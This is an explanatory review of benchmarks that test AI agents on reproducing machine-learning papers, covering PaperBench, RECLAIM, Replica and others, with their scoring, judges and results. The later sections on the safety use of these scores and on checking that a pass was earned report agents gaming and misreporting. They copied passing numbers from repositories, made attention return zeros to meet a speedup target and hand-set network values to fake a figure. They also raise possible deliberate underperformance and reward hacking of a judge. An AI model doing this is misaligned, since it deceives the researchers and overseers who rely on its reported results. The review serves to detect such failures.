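| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI | 4.8% | 5.9% | 32.1% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in OpenHands | 4.8% | 5.9% | 20.8% | 32.6% |
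| Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands | 3.6% | 2.9% | 22.4% | 35.2% |

Zhou and colleagues write that only the surrounding code differs between the settings, and conclude that working from scratch is substantially harder. But the tasks differ too, so the comparison isn't controlled. The percentages are consistent with 166 tasks inside a repository and 34 without one, which would make the best scores, 13.9% and 8.8%, 23 of 166 and 3 of 34. Even the largest drop, GPT-5.1-Codex's fall from 13.9% to 5.9%, could easily be chance, since one more success without a repository would have raised the 5.9% to 8.8%.

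DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder both passed a much larger share of the tests when the repository was gone. Losing useful code is unlikely to have helped them, so the 34 from-scratch tasks probably involve simpler features or have easier tests. To measure the value of the surrounding code, a benchmark would need to use the same features in both settings.

Zhou and colleagues got a clearer result from a smaller experiment, in which they let the agents see the tests used to grade them on 30 of the tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex's success rate rose from 20% to 63%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 10% to 60%. The agents may have written some of their code to fit those particular tests, which is a good reason to keep the final tests hidden, as FrontierCS 2 does. But gains this large suggest that the development scores in FrontierCS 2 also help considerably.

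### Single functions and written feedback

*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the effect of feedback on research code. It has 102 tasks drawn from machine-learning papers and their repositories. Each task is to implement a particular part of a paper's method, from a single function to a whole class.

Unit tests score the agent's code by running it and the original code with the same random seed and comparing the outputs. This can catch a wrong formula that would barely change the result of a shortened experiment. But it takes much more preparation than AutoExperiment's rule. The team had 26 PhD-level researchers choose the papers and check the instructions and tests.

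If the code fails, the agent can revise it for up to ten rounds. A language model, o4-mini, acts as a supervising researcher who can see the original code and writes the feedback. Miao and colleagues compared five levels of feedback, each adding to the one before.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the failure and the log | 29.4% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
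| Plus a short description of the error | 45.1% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Plus the reason for it | 55.9% | 43.1% | 33.3% |
| Plus advice in words on how to fix it | 63.7% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| Plus the original code | 71.6% | 70.6% | 48.0% |

The agent comes closest to working alone in the first row, but even there it learns that its code has failed. In AutoExperiment it would find out only if the code crashed. The later rows mostly measure how well an agent uses help from someone who knows the answer. GPT-5 still failed 28% of the tasks when the feedback included the original code. Part of the reason may be the harness, which allowed only three actions, such as reading or writing a file, before it submitted the code automatically.

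Miao and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the errors by cause, and human checkers agreed with it on 98% of a sample of 100. Only 11% of the errors in GPT-5's own code were basic programming mistakes. Misunderstanding the paper or the instructions caused 34%, and missing background knowledge or context, such as a convention the paper didn't spell out, caused 50%. Better debugging would do little about those errors, because the agent first has to know what the code should compute.

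Similar benchmarks differ mainly in how they score the code. SciReplicate-Bench and LMR-BENCH also use unit tests, while Garikaparthi and colleagues list ResearchCodeBench as checking for equivalence.

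## Giving the agent the paper and no code

In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the agent has only the paper and must write the whole project, whereas in FrontierCS 2 it has a repository to build on.

### PaperBench step by step

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, highlighted in 2024. It excludes papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. Each paper also needed an author willing to help with the grading criteria, and 20 of the 42 authors contacted agreed. Authors who doubted their own results may have been less willing, so these papers could be easier to replicate than most.

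A run has four steps:

1. The agent gets the paper, including its results, and an addendum in which the authors clear up points that the paper leaves vague. It doesn't see the grading criteria.
2. The agent writes a repository containing a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments. In the first tests it had 12 hours, one GPU and access to the web.
3. The benchmark team copies the repository to a new machine and runs the script there.
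4. A language model, called the judge, grades the code and the output against a rubric, a tree of separately graded requirements.

Almost all of these papers, unlike some in RECLAIM, have their authors' code online, but the agent may not look at that code or at anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

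The fresh run in step 3 shows that the code works on a machine other than the agent's. It also stops an agent from submitting a table of results that its code never produced, because the judge accepts only result files that the script has created or changed. A script could still write the published numbers into a new file. The judge would have to catch this when grading the code, because it doesn't see the source code when grading results.

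### How the grades become a percentage

The top of the tree is the replication as a whole. Below it are the paper's main contributions, which divide into smaller and smaller parts. At the ends are requirements, called leaves, that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. There are three kinds:

- **Code:** the source code contains a correct version of some step.
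- **Execution:** the script actually carried out the step.
- **Result:** the outcome agrees with the paper.

Every item has a weight for its importance relative to the other items under the same heading, and each heading's score is the weighted average of the items below it. A very small rubric for the invented photo-sorting paper might look like this, with the weights in brackets.

| Part of the paper | Requirement | Kind | Grade |
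|---|---|---|---|
| New loss (2) | Computes the loss as the paper defines it (2) | Code | 1 |
| | Uses the loss in training (1) | Code | 1 |
| Main experiment (3) | Measures accuracy on the test photographs (1) | Code | 1 |
| | Trains with the old and new losses (1) | Execution | 1 |
| | The new loss gives higher accuracy (2) | Result | 0 |
| Second dataset (1) | Loads the second dataset (1) | Code | 1 |
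| | Trains on it with both losses (1) | Execution | 0 |
| | The new loss gives higher accuracy again (2) | Result | 0 |

The new loss scores (2 + 1) / 3 = 1, the main experiment (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the second dataset (1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. The total is

(2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.625,

or 62.5%, even though the agent hasn't replicated any of the paper's results.

Real rubrics are far larger. The rubrics for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per rubric. Each took several weeks to write and agree with the paper's author. PaperBench's overall score is the average over papers, so a paper with 69 leaves counts as much as one with 1,963.

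### Why PaperBench doesn't just compare numbers

AutoExperiment's scorer can require a match within 5% because the agent's code and the reference code run the same experiment with the same settings. An agent working from the paper alone must choose many settings itself, and a correct replication may give somewhat different numbers. The result requirements therefore often describe a pattern. For example, one requirement is that removing a certain component lowers the average F1 score in every setup in the paper.

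The authors' code wouldn't be a reliable standard either. Starace and colleagues found that it was often incomplete or buggy, and they don't expect it to get a perfect score.

The other reason is to give partial credit. Even the best human attempts scored only 8.9% on the result requirements, so a test that counted only those would put almost every agent near zero, whether it had written most of the project correctly or none of it.

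However, PaperBench scores can't be added to AutoExperiment's curve. AutoExperiment reports the percentage of runs that got every number right, whereas PaperBench reports the average share of requirements met, by weight, and a run can earn partial credit without meeting any of the requirements about results. Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.8% on AutoExperiment with one function missing, 9.6% with two missing, and 21.0% on PaperBench, so plotting the scores together would make writing an entire project look easier than writing two functions.

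### How accurate is the judge?

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single submission, while OpenAI's o3-mini could grade one for about $66. To test the model, Starace and colleagues graded replications of five papers by hand and compared their grades with the model's. The model agreed with the human graders on 83% of requirements and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.83. Random guessing would get an F1 of 0.49.

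The judge was much better at grading results (0.94) than code (0.72), probably because comparing two numbers in a log is easier than deciding whether a long program implements an equation correctly.

A single wrong grade can change the total a lot in a small rubric. If the judge wrongly failed the code for the new loss in the example above, the total would fall from 62.5% to 40.3%. With hundreds of leaves, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, but a consistently lenient judge would still raise every score. The judge can't have been very lenient with weak submissions, because o3-mini's own submissions averaged 2.6%.

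Small, specific requirements seem to be essential for grading. The judge gave one submission 93% when it graded the whole replication at once, 48% when it graded nine parts, and 25% when it graded all 361 requirements separately. This is only one submission, but it's a good reason to distrust a language model's overall verdict on a long piece of work.

Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the agent's script and the judge grades only the code requirements. Grading costs about $10 per paper, and the agent doesn't need a GPU. But the submission in the example would score 100%, because it meets all four code requirements. The variant also relies entirely on the judge's weakest kind of grading. For o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the correlation between code-only and full scores was just 0.48.

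### The first scores and the human comparison

The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) in the BasicAgent harness, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored less than 10%. Most models often stopped early, saying they had finished or run into a problem they couldn't solve.

IterativeAgent, which prevents this, raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the harness. The agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes in the fresh run, although the limit was 12 hours.

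For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three of them independently tried to reproduce each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers that received 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

| | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
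|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), 20 papers | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 with 36 hours, 20 papers | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Agents could write a fair amount of plausible code, but they rarely got it to run and produce the paper's results. People had the same difficulty to a lesser degree. The o1 agent led for most of the first day but hardly improved after the first hour, and people had overtaken it after 24 hours.

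The human score of 41.4% is a rough baseline. It is the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's score appears to be an average of three runs, which favours the humans. The participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the score doesn't measure unaided human performance.

### Have agents passed the human level?

The scores published in 2026 are still below 41.4% on the full benchmark, but far above what the human participants achieved on the code-only variant. The variant, harness and judge differ between sources, so interpreting a score requires knowing all three.

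| Source | Variant | Harness | Judge | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | Full | BasicAgent | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 21.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full | Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full | AiScientist | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | 33.7% |
| Qwen | Code only | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Qwen | Code only | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
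| Qwen | Code only | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |

The human score is based on only three papers, so the closest comparison uses the agents' results on those three. In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 in Codex averages 33.1% on them and AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash averages 33.9%. Taking the best result on each paper from any of their systems gives an average of 40.2%, about one point below the human score. However, a different model graded the human attempts, and that could easily explain the gap.

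The code-only scores come from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, which published them with its Qwen3.8 model in August 2026. Qwen's table labels the benchmark "PaperBench" and gives the variant only in a note below, so a reader who misses the note might think a score of 93.0% is more than twice the human level. The relevant human score is 72.4%, for code requirements, and four of the five models in the table beat it by 8 to 21 points. The comparison is loose because the human score covers three papers and comes from a different judge, but leads of that size make it likely that current models write more complete code for these papers than the participants did in 48 hours.

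The strongest models of late 2026 may well have passed 41.4% on the full benchmark too, but this is a guess from their code-only scores, and confirming it would require running the full test. Newer models could also have memorised the papers' original code, which has been online since about 2024. Starace and colleagues thought memorisation was unlikely to have affected the models they tested but warned that it could affect later ones.

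Complete replications were still uncommon in October 2026, at least outside machine learning. GPT-6 Astra had the best full-replication rate on PaperBenchX, at 13.98%, according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). The benchmark's 93 tasks come largely from the natural sciences and engineering.

### Replica and Faraday

Each PaperBench rubric takes weeks of work, so a version with thousands of papers would be hard to build. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had language models write the rubrics and used the resulting grades to train an agent.

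Replica has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. The agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to produce that figure by running the experiment behind it. It has an hour and one-seventh of a GPU, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro found and removed the figures, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

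Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. Each rubric covers five things:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements the paper's method
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The judge, GPT-5.5 in Codex, has ten minutes to inspect the agent's files and can rerun the code. Unlike the agent, it sees the original figure. It scores each of the five from 0 to 1 and averages the scores.

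Falck and colleagues used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on 242 machine-learning tasks to produce an agent called Faraday. Faraday decides what to test and can hand the coding to Codex, which runs GPT-5.5, a far larger model. Faraday then checks the work Codex returns.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. A fairer test is the 68 tasks about AI in other sciences that it had never seen. It outscored both models on 60% of those, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

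This result suggests that a small model can learn to direct a large one. The training clearly mattered, since the untrained Qwen model had the same access to Codex and did worse than every other agent tested. The result doesn't show that a small model can replicate papers better than a large one, because Faraday had GPT-5.5's help.

All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data contains less about these papers and because newer experiments are harder to scale down. If the first explanation is right, the agents' success on older papers is partly due to training data about those papers.

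### Better replications or just better grades?

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the reward. If the judge gives higher scores for features such as figures that look like the original or more experiments, the agent can learn to produce those without replicating the paper any better. The final evaluation used the same kind of judge as the training, so these habits would also raise the final scores.

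Falck and colleagues hid the rubric from the agent. The judge could read the code and the full record of the run, so a convincing figure alone wouldn't earn full marks. They also tried to get the same improvement by using the judge's comments to rewrite the instructions for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds, but this barely helped. If a few simple tricks were enough to raise the score, some of them would probably have ended up in the rewritten instructions.

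Some individual runs are also encouraging. In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular signal. When training failed, Codex tried to set the network's values by hand, which would have given the right picture without any learning. Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked.

However, this example comes from the runs where Faraday beat the other agents by the widest margins. Averaged over the training tasks, Faraday scored about the same as Claude for implementing the paper's method. Its advantage came from more thorough experiments, better support for the claim and closer resemblance to the original figure. The first two could be real improvements in replication, but an agent might gain marks on the third just by making its figure look right.

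The human evidence is also mixed. In one study, experts compared runs by the three agents without knowing which was which, and ranked Faraday's first in 29 of 41 comparisons. Chance would give about 14. But the researchers included only cases in which the judge had already put Faraday ahead by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result shows that the judge is usually right when its scores differ widely. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

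In a second study, experts ranked six runs for each of ten tasks. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If no runs are tied, the fraction of pairs of runs that two rankings place in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2.

| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The judge and itself, on a second try | 0.66 | 83% |
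| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge and an expert | 0.19 | 60% |

The tasks were ones on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on typical tasks is probably higher. Still, the judge was much more consistent with itself than with the experts. Consistency makes training more stable, but it also means a bias in the judge would push the agent in the same direction every time.

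Faraday has probably learned to do something useful, but the size of its lead is uncertain. In a good test, experts would rank runs from randomly chosen tasks, and a judge based on a different model would grade the same runs with rubrics that weren't used in training. PaperBench would be another independent test. Falck and colleagues think an agent trained on a wider range of tasks might be general enough to attempt it.

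### Replication scores in safety frameworks

An AI system that can replicate machine-learning papers on its own can do much of the work of improving AI systems. Starace and colleagues warn that such systems could speed up progress so much that developers have too little time to assess the risks of each new model. They proposed PaperBench as a measure of this ability for use in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These safety policies tie certain safeguards to what a model can do. The proposal isn't evidence that Anthropic or Google DeepMind adopted the benchmark.

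OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, includes PaperBench among four tests of whether a model could help to improve AI. OpenAI used only the ten papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data, and the model couldn't browse the web. GPT-5.2-Codex did better than any earlier OpenAI model, but OpenAI concluded from the four tests that the model was below the "High" threshold, which corresponds to a capable mid-career research engineer.

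That was in December 2025. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, under which it rated GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026), but it may have replaced the tests since then. The 2025 report therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI, or any other laboratory, still relies on PaperBench.

For this purpose, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it could make a model look safer than it is. A weak harness or a short time limit can lower the score, as the first results showed. Starace and colleagues add that a model might deliberately do badly, and they leave it to later research whether models can do this convincingly on PaperBench. Several models already score around 90% on the code-only variant, so it can't measure much further progress, and it doesn't test whether a model can get its experiments to work.

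## Papers whose authors released only part of their work

PaperBench's agents work without code because the benchmark's rules forbid them to look at it. In RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues released in September 2026, any missing code is missing because the authors didn't publish it. The benchmark has 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The agent gets the paper and whatever its authors released, which puts each paper in one of three groups:

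- **Run** (34 papers): the authors released the code, the data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the agent can run the experiment directly.
- **Retrain** (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model first.
- **Reimplement** (33 papers): there is no code, so the agent has to write it from the paper. The data is still public.

The first two groups test reproduction and the third tests replication.

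The team found these papers by having a language model look for the code, data and weights of 1,000 NeurIPS papers, then checking a pool of 200 by hand. Of the 687 papers that the model could fully classify, 33% belonged in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. Papers without code are therefore much more common in RECLAIM than at NeurIPS.

The three groups are also a simplification, because a repository can be incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to audit 100 randomly chosen papers from the same conference. Of these, 87 had released code, but in only eight of them the system found the code behind every result it traced. It may have overlooked some code, though when 11 researchers checked 120 of the problems it reported, they judged only 1.7% to be wrong. RECLAIM largely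 avoids this difficulty by testing one result per paper.

### Fixing the target in advance

Before any agent starts, Salunkhe and colleagues set the target result, the allowed error and the GPU time limit. They choose the experiment that needs the least compute among those that support the paper's main claim.

One paper in the Run group, SharpZO, adapts a model that handles images and text to new tasks. It does this by running the model forwards only, without the backward pass normally used to work out how to adjust it. The target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, after training on 16 examples per class. Unless a paper states its own tolerance, RECLAIM accepts results within 5% of the target, which here would be about 75.4% to 83.4%.

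For 62 of the papers, the target is a number like this. For most of the others, the agent has to beat an older method or reach a threshold. The agent gets 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. SharpZO's experiment takes about four minutes and has a limit of eight hours, so the agent has time for many failed attempts.

AutoExperiment compares the agent's result with a fresh run of the authors' code, while RECLAIM compares it with the published number. A RECLAIM success is therefore better evidence that the paper is right, but an agent can also fail because the paper is wrong. The agent sees the published number but has to find the experiment's settings in the paper.

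### Results in the three groups

Four agents each tried every paper once, using the same simple harness. Three ran on open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7), and the fourth ran on Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta offers over the internet. A separate language model judged from the logs whether each run had succeeded.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
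| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

The best scores are 41% in Run, 27% in Retrain and 15% in Reimplement, though the Run and Reimplement scores belong to different agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell from 41% in Run to 12% in Reimplement, a gap so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Its drop from 41% in Run to 27% in Retrain is much weaker evidence of a real difference, since a drop that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time. A benchmark would need about 180 papers in each group to reliably detect a true difference of that size.

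The other three agents did slightly better on Retrain than on Run, so there is little sign that missing weights made the task harder. Missing code probably did make it harder, since all four agents did worst on Reimplement.

Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models because of the cost. Stronger models would probably score higher in all three groups, but nobody knows whether the gap between the groups would shrink.

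### How the runs failed

The most common failure, in 76 of the 400 runs, was that the agent carried out the right experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Of these runs, 37 were in the Retrain group, where chance variation in training can change the result. The team didn't reproduce the papers by hand on the same machines, so they can't tell how many of the 76 misses the agent caused.

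For example, MiniMax-M2.7 ran the authors' code for SemCoT, a paper about language-model reasoning, and got 39% on a set of arithmetic problems where the paper reports about 46%. The authors' test file had 200 problems, although the paper says 300. A 5% margin around 46% is 2.3 points either way, and a model with a true accuracy of 46% would miss that margin about half the time on 200 randomly chosen problems. The agent could have investigated further, but it stopped with 31 of its 32 GPU hours unused.

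Failed runs used an average of 29% of the budget, which suggests that agents typically stopped early. On the 12 papers with a 96-hour budget, agents used 6% of their time and succeeded in one of 48 runs.

Of the 63 runs that failed mainly because the agent never checked its code against the paper's numbers, 38 were in the Reimplement group. In one of these runs, the agent's version of an older method reached 54.2%, while the paper reports 61.4% for it. The gap strongly suggested a basic error, but the agent still added the paper's new idea to the faulty version and reached 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%.

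Another 46 runs carried out the wrong experiment. In one, Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a paper's training procedure from the formula in the text. After two epochs, the model was 11.8% accurate on a ten-class task, barely better than guessing, while a standard procedure reached 83%. The authors had released no code that the agent could have used to find what was wrong with its version, so it used the standard procedure and reported that result, even though the paper had proposed its own method as an improvement on that kind of training.

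Some failures had more to do with the computers than with the papers. Library problems took up most of 24 runs, partly because the team's cluster had ARM processors, for which many Python packages have no ready-made version. The success rate in the Run group might well have been higher on an ordinary machine.

### How the successful runs differed

Agents used the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs and in 160 of the 299 failed runs that the team classified. Much of this difference arises because papers in the Reimplement group have no such script and agents usually failed on them. In the other two groups, which had 60 successes and 208 failures, agents must have used the script in nearly all of the successes and at least three-quarters of the failures.

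The successful agents also fixed bugs in the released code and confirmed that the fixes worked. TAMI, for example, uses a setting of 0.9, but its released training script never passed that value on, so the program used 0.5 without an error message. Muse Spark 1.2 found the bug by reading the code. After the fix, five training runs averaged 98.90, compared with the published 98.89.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a similar fault in the code for LayerNorm Scaling, a small change to how language models process numbers between layers. The program converted the option "LNS" to lower case and then looked for it in upper case, so the new method never switched on. The agent found this by comparing the code with an older copy in the paper's supplement. Before starting any GPU training, it confirmed that its fix changed the model's output.

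This run counts as a success, but it gives the paper only weak support. The target was a perplexity of 25.76 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), and the agent got 24.93. However, the ordinary model, without the new method, also did better than in the paper:

| | Ordinary model | With LayerNorm Scaling | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.97 |
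| Agent | 25.07 | 24.93 | 0.14 |

The agent trained each version only once, so the small improvement may be due to chance. Still, the paper's claim is about the improvement, and most of it disappeared. When a paper claims an improvement, a benchmark builder should set a target for the difference between the two methods as well as for the new method's score.

### Artificial and natural gaps

AutoExperiment uses the same four papers however much code is missing, but all four are well documented and have working code. RECLAIM does include the gaps and faults of real releases, but each of its groups contains different papers, so the papers without code may be harder for other reasons, such as a vaguer description of the method.

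By the team's estimates, the average target experiment takes about 4 GPU hours in the Run group, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. Agents almost always failed on the 12 papers with a 96-hour budget, eight of which are in the Reimplement group. But these 12 papers explain only a small part of the gap in success rates. Without them, the four agents' combined success rate would be 23% in Run, 24% or 25% in Retrain, and 12% or 13% in Reimplement.

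A better study would combine the two designs. The researchers would start with papers whose authors had released everything, and run the code to confirm the target result. Each agent would then attempt every paper in four versions: with the full release, without the weights, with the functions that implement the new idea masked, and without any code. The target, tolerance and GPU budget would stay the same across versions. The agents would also attempt papers that never had code, chosen to be similar to the others in topic and in the amount of computing they need.

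Suppose agents succeeded on 60% of the papers with the full release, 30% of the same papers without the code, and 20% of the papers whose code was never released. Missing code would then account for 30 points of the 40-percentage-point gap between the first and last rates, and other features of the papers would account for the remaining 10.

Comparing versions of the same paper would also require fewer papers. If 20% of papers were solvable only with the weights and 6% only without them (because of chance), about 100 papers would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Running four agents on four versions of 100 papers would cost about $20,000 at RECLAIM's average of $12 per run. The papers would have to be newer than the models' training data, which might otherwise include the removed code.

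### One researcher and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to replicate 255 papers from 1984 to 2017, writing all the code without looking at the authors' versions. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%, which gives some idea of how well a person can reproduce papers this way.

Success usually meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. Raff had to check more of each paper than an agent in RECLAIM does, but his margins were looser. For example, if a paper claimed a 700-fold speedup, a 300-fold speedup was close enough.

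The 63.5% isn't a fair human comparison for the agents' 15%. Raff had no deadline and worked on one replication intermittently for four and a half years. Many of the papers described well-known methods that lecture notes also explained. Raff also excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. That kept the attempts independent, but it probably raised the success rate, because people are most likely to look at the code when they are stuck.

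Raff found no significant link between whether authors had released their code and whether he could replicate the paper without it. This is some evidence against the idea that papers without code are harder to replicate because their authors describe their methods less well. It isn't conclusive, because Raff could have missed a moderate difference, and most of the papers are from a time when fewer authors were expected to publish code.

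Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Some of this gap may have other causes, since authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him try harder. But the authors' help also mattered, because he often asked about details that stop a replication, such as a missing step or setting. An agent in RECLAIM can't ask the authors anything, and one in PaperBench gets only the clarifications that the authors gave in advance.

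Raff never managed to replicate a paper that needed a computing cluster, and RECLAIM's agents did worst on the papers that needed the most computing. Raff and the agents both had access to the necessary hardware, so the likely reason in both cases is that bigger experiments are more complicated.

### ICML 2026 Open Reproductions

In summer 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and the research website AlphaXiv invited people to use coding agents to test the papers from that year's ICML conference. One reason, according to the *Reproducing ICML 2026* guide for agents, was that many AI papers come without code or are hard to reproduce. The challenge ran from July 15 to August 2, and the first 750 people to join and ask received $20 of GPU credit, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026).

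Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that the 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks, which record what their agents ran and found. The logbooks covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. By comparison, the older Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge accepted 16 papers for its 2026 edition (*MLRC 2026*, 2026).

An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers. That is an easy threshold to meet, because the average paper has 16 claims. If every claim had an independent 5% chance of being confirmed, 56% of papers would meet it. The judge found only 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced, which is closer to what people normally mean by "reproducing a paper".

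Many of the tests were also very small. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper about running language models more efficiently by dividing the work between a local device and the cloud. The experiment gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten maths problems and counted the correct answers, which can't test a claim about efficiency. The logbook labels its results "toy-scale" and lists none as verified. But it still counts as one of the 6,816 logbooks, so much less reproduction took place than that number suggests.

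At least one claim was refuted or disputed in 23% of the papers. In 242 papers, different teams reached conflicting results, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. Some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong when people reviewed them.

Other findings by participants held up, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code used a different loss function from the one in its theory. In another case, padding tokens (filler that makes texts the same length) had distorted the evaluation. Abid reports that several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers.

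## Checking that a pass was earned

An agent can report the right number without doing the work the number is meant to measure. A scorer that checks only the number will miss this.

| How the agent got the number | What gives it away | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| It remembered the authors' public code | Its code shares long passages or odd details with the original that aren't in the paper | Renaming the code, altering the method, or using a paper newer than the model |
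| It copied a result from a file in the repository | The reported number differs from the one its own run produced | Tracing the number to a run |
| It entered a constant | The result stays the same when the data change | Rerunning the code on different data |
| It measured the wrong thing | The settings in the log don't match the target | Comparing the log with the paper |
| It used a different method | The code lacks the paper's main step | Reading the code, or testing the new function by itself |

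A score that depends on remembering the authors' code poorly predicts how the agent would do on a new paper, even though remembering the code breaks no rule and the code may work perfectly.

### How it happens in practice

According to Salunkhe and colleagues, in nine of RECLAIM's 400 runs the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target, then found a passing number in the original authors' repository and reported that instead of its own result.

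An agent can measure the wrong thing by mistake. One RECLAIM paper, TTPL, is about finding short routes through thousands of points. The target was a route 3.25% longer than the best possible, with an option called MVDF switched off. Qwen3.6-27B ran the program with the option set to "True" and then to "False", and both times got 2.86%, which is the paper's result with MVDF on. It correctly worked out that the program treats any text, even "False", as true. But in the next step it concluded that MVDF had been off, and it then reported a success.

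It is hardest to spot that an agent has used a different method from the paper's when the target measures only one property. Neural Block Linearization speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention calculations with simpler ones, and the target was a 1.2-fold speedup. When a faithful version was too slow, MiniMax-M2.7 made the attention step return zeros. This is faster, but it isn't the paper's method, and it probably makes the model's answers worse. The shortcut would have been much less attractive if the target had also included answer quality.

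A result far better than the published one is also a warning sign. The 2.86% result beat its target, and so did the run in which Muse Spark 1.2 replaced a paper's training procedure with a standard one and reached 89.26% accuracy against a target of 79.01%. A rule that accepts only results within 5% of the target, above or below, rejects both. But 35 of RECLAIM's 100 targets only require the agent to beat a baseline or clear a threshold, so for those papers the scorer has to examine the method.

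### RECLAIM's auditor

RECLAIM's scorer, which Salunkhe and colleagues call the auditor, is Claude Sonnet 5 with access to the agent's report, logs and saved files. It treats everything in the report as unverified, so for each number it looks for the command that produced it and checks that the run used the right data, settings and scale. It can also recompute a result. For the forecasting model Toto, it ran the Toto authors' averaging code on the agent's raw predictions and got the same error score as the agent.

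The auditor gives each run a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. It also flags problems as low, medium or high in severity. An ordinary program then sets the score to zero if any flag is high, so the auditor can't excuse a serious violation it has recorded. This happened in 53 runs. Not all of these were cheating, because measuring the wrong dataset can also get a high-severity flag.

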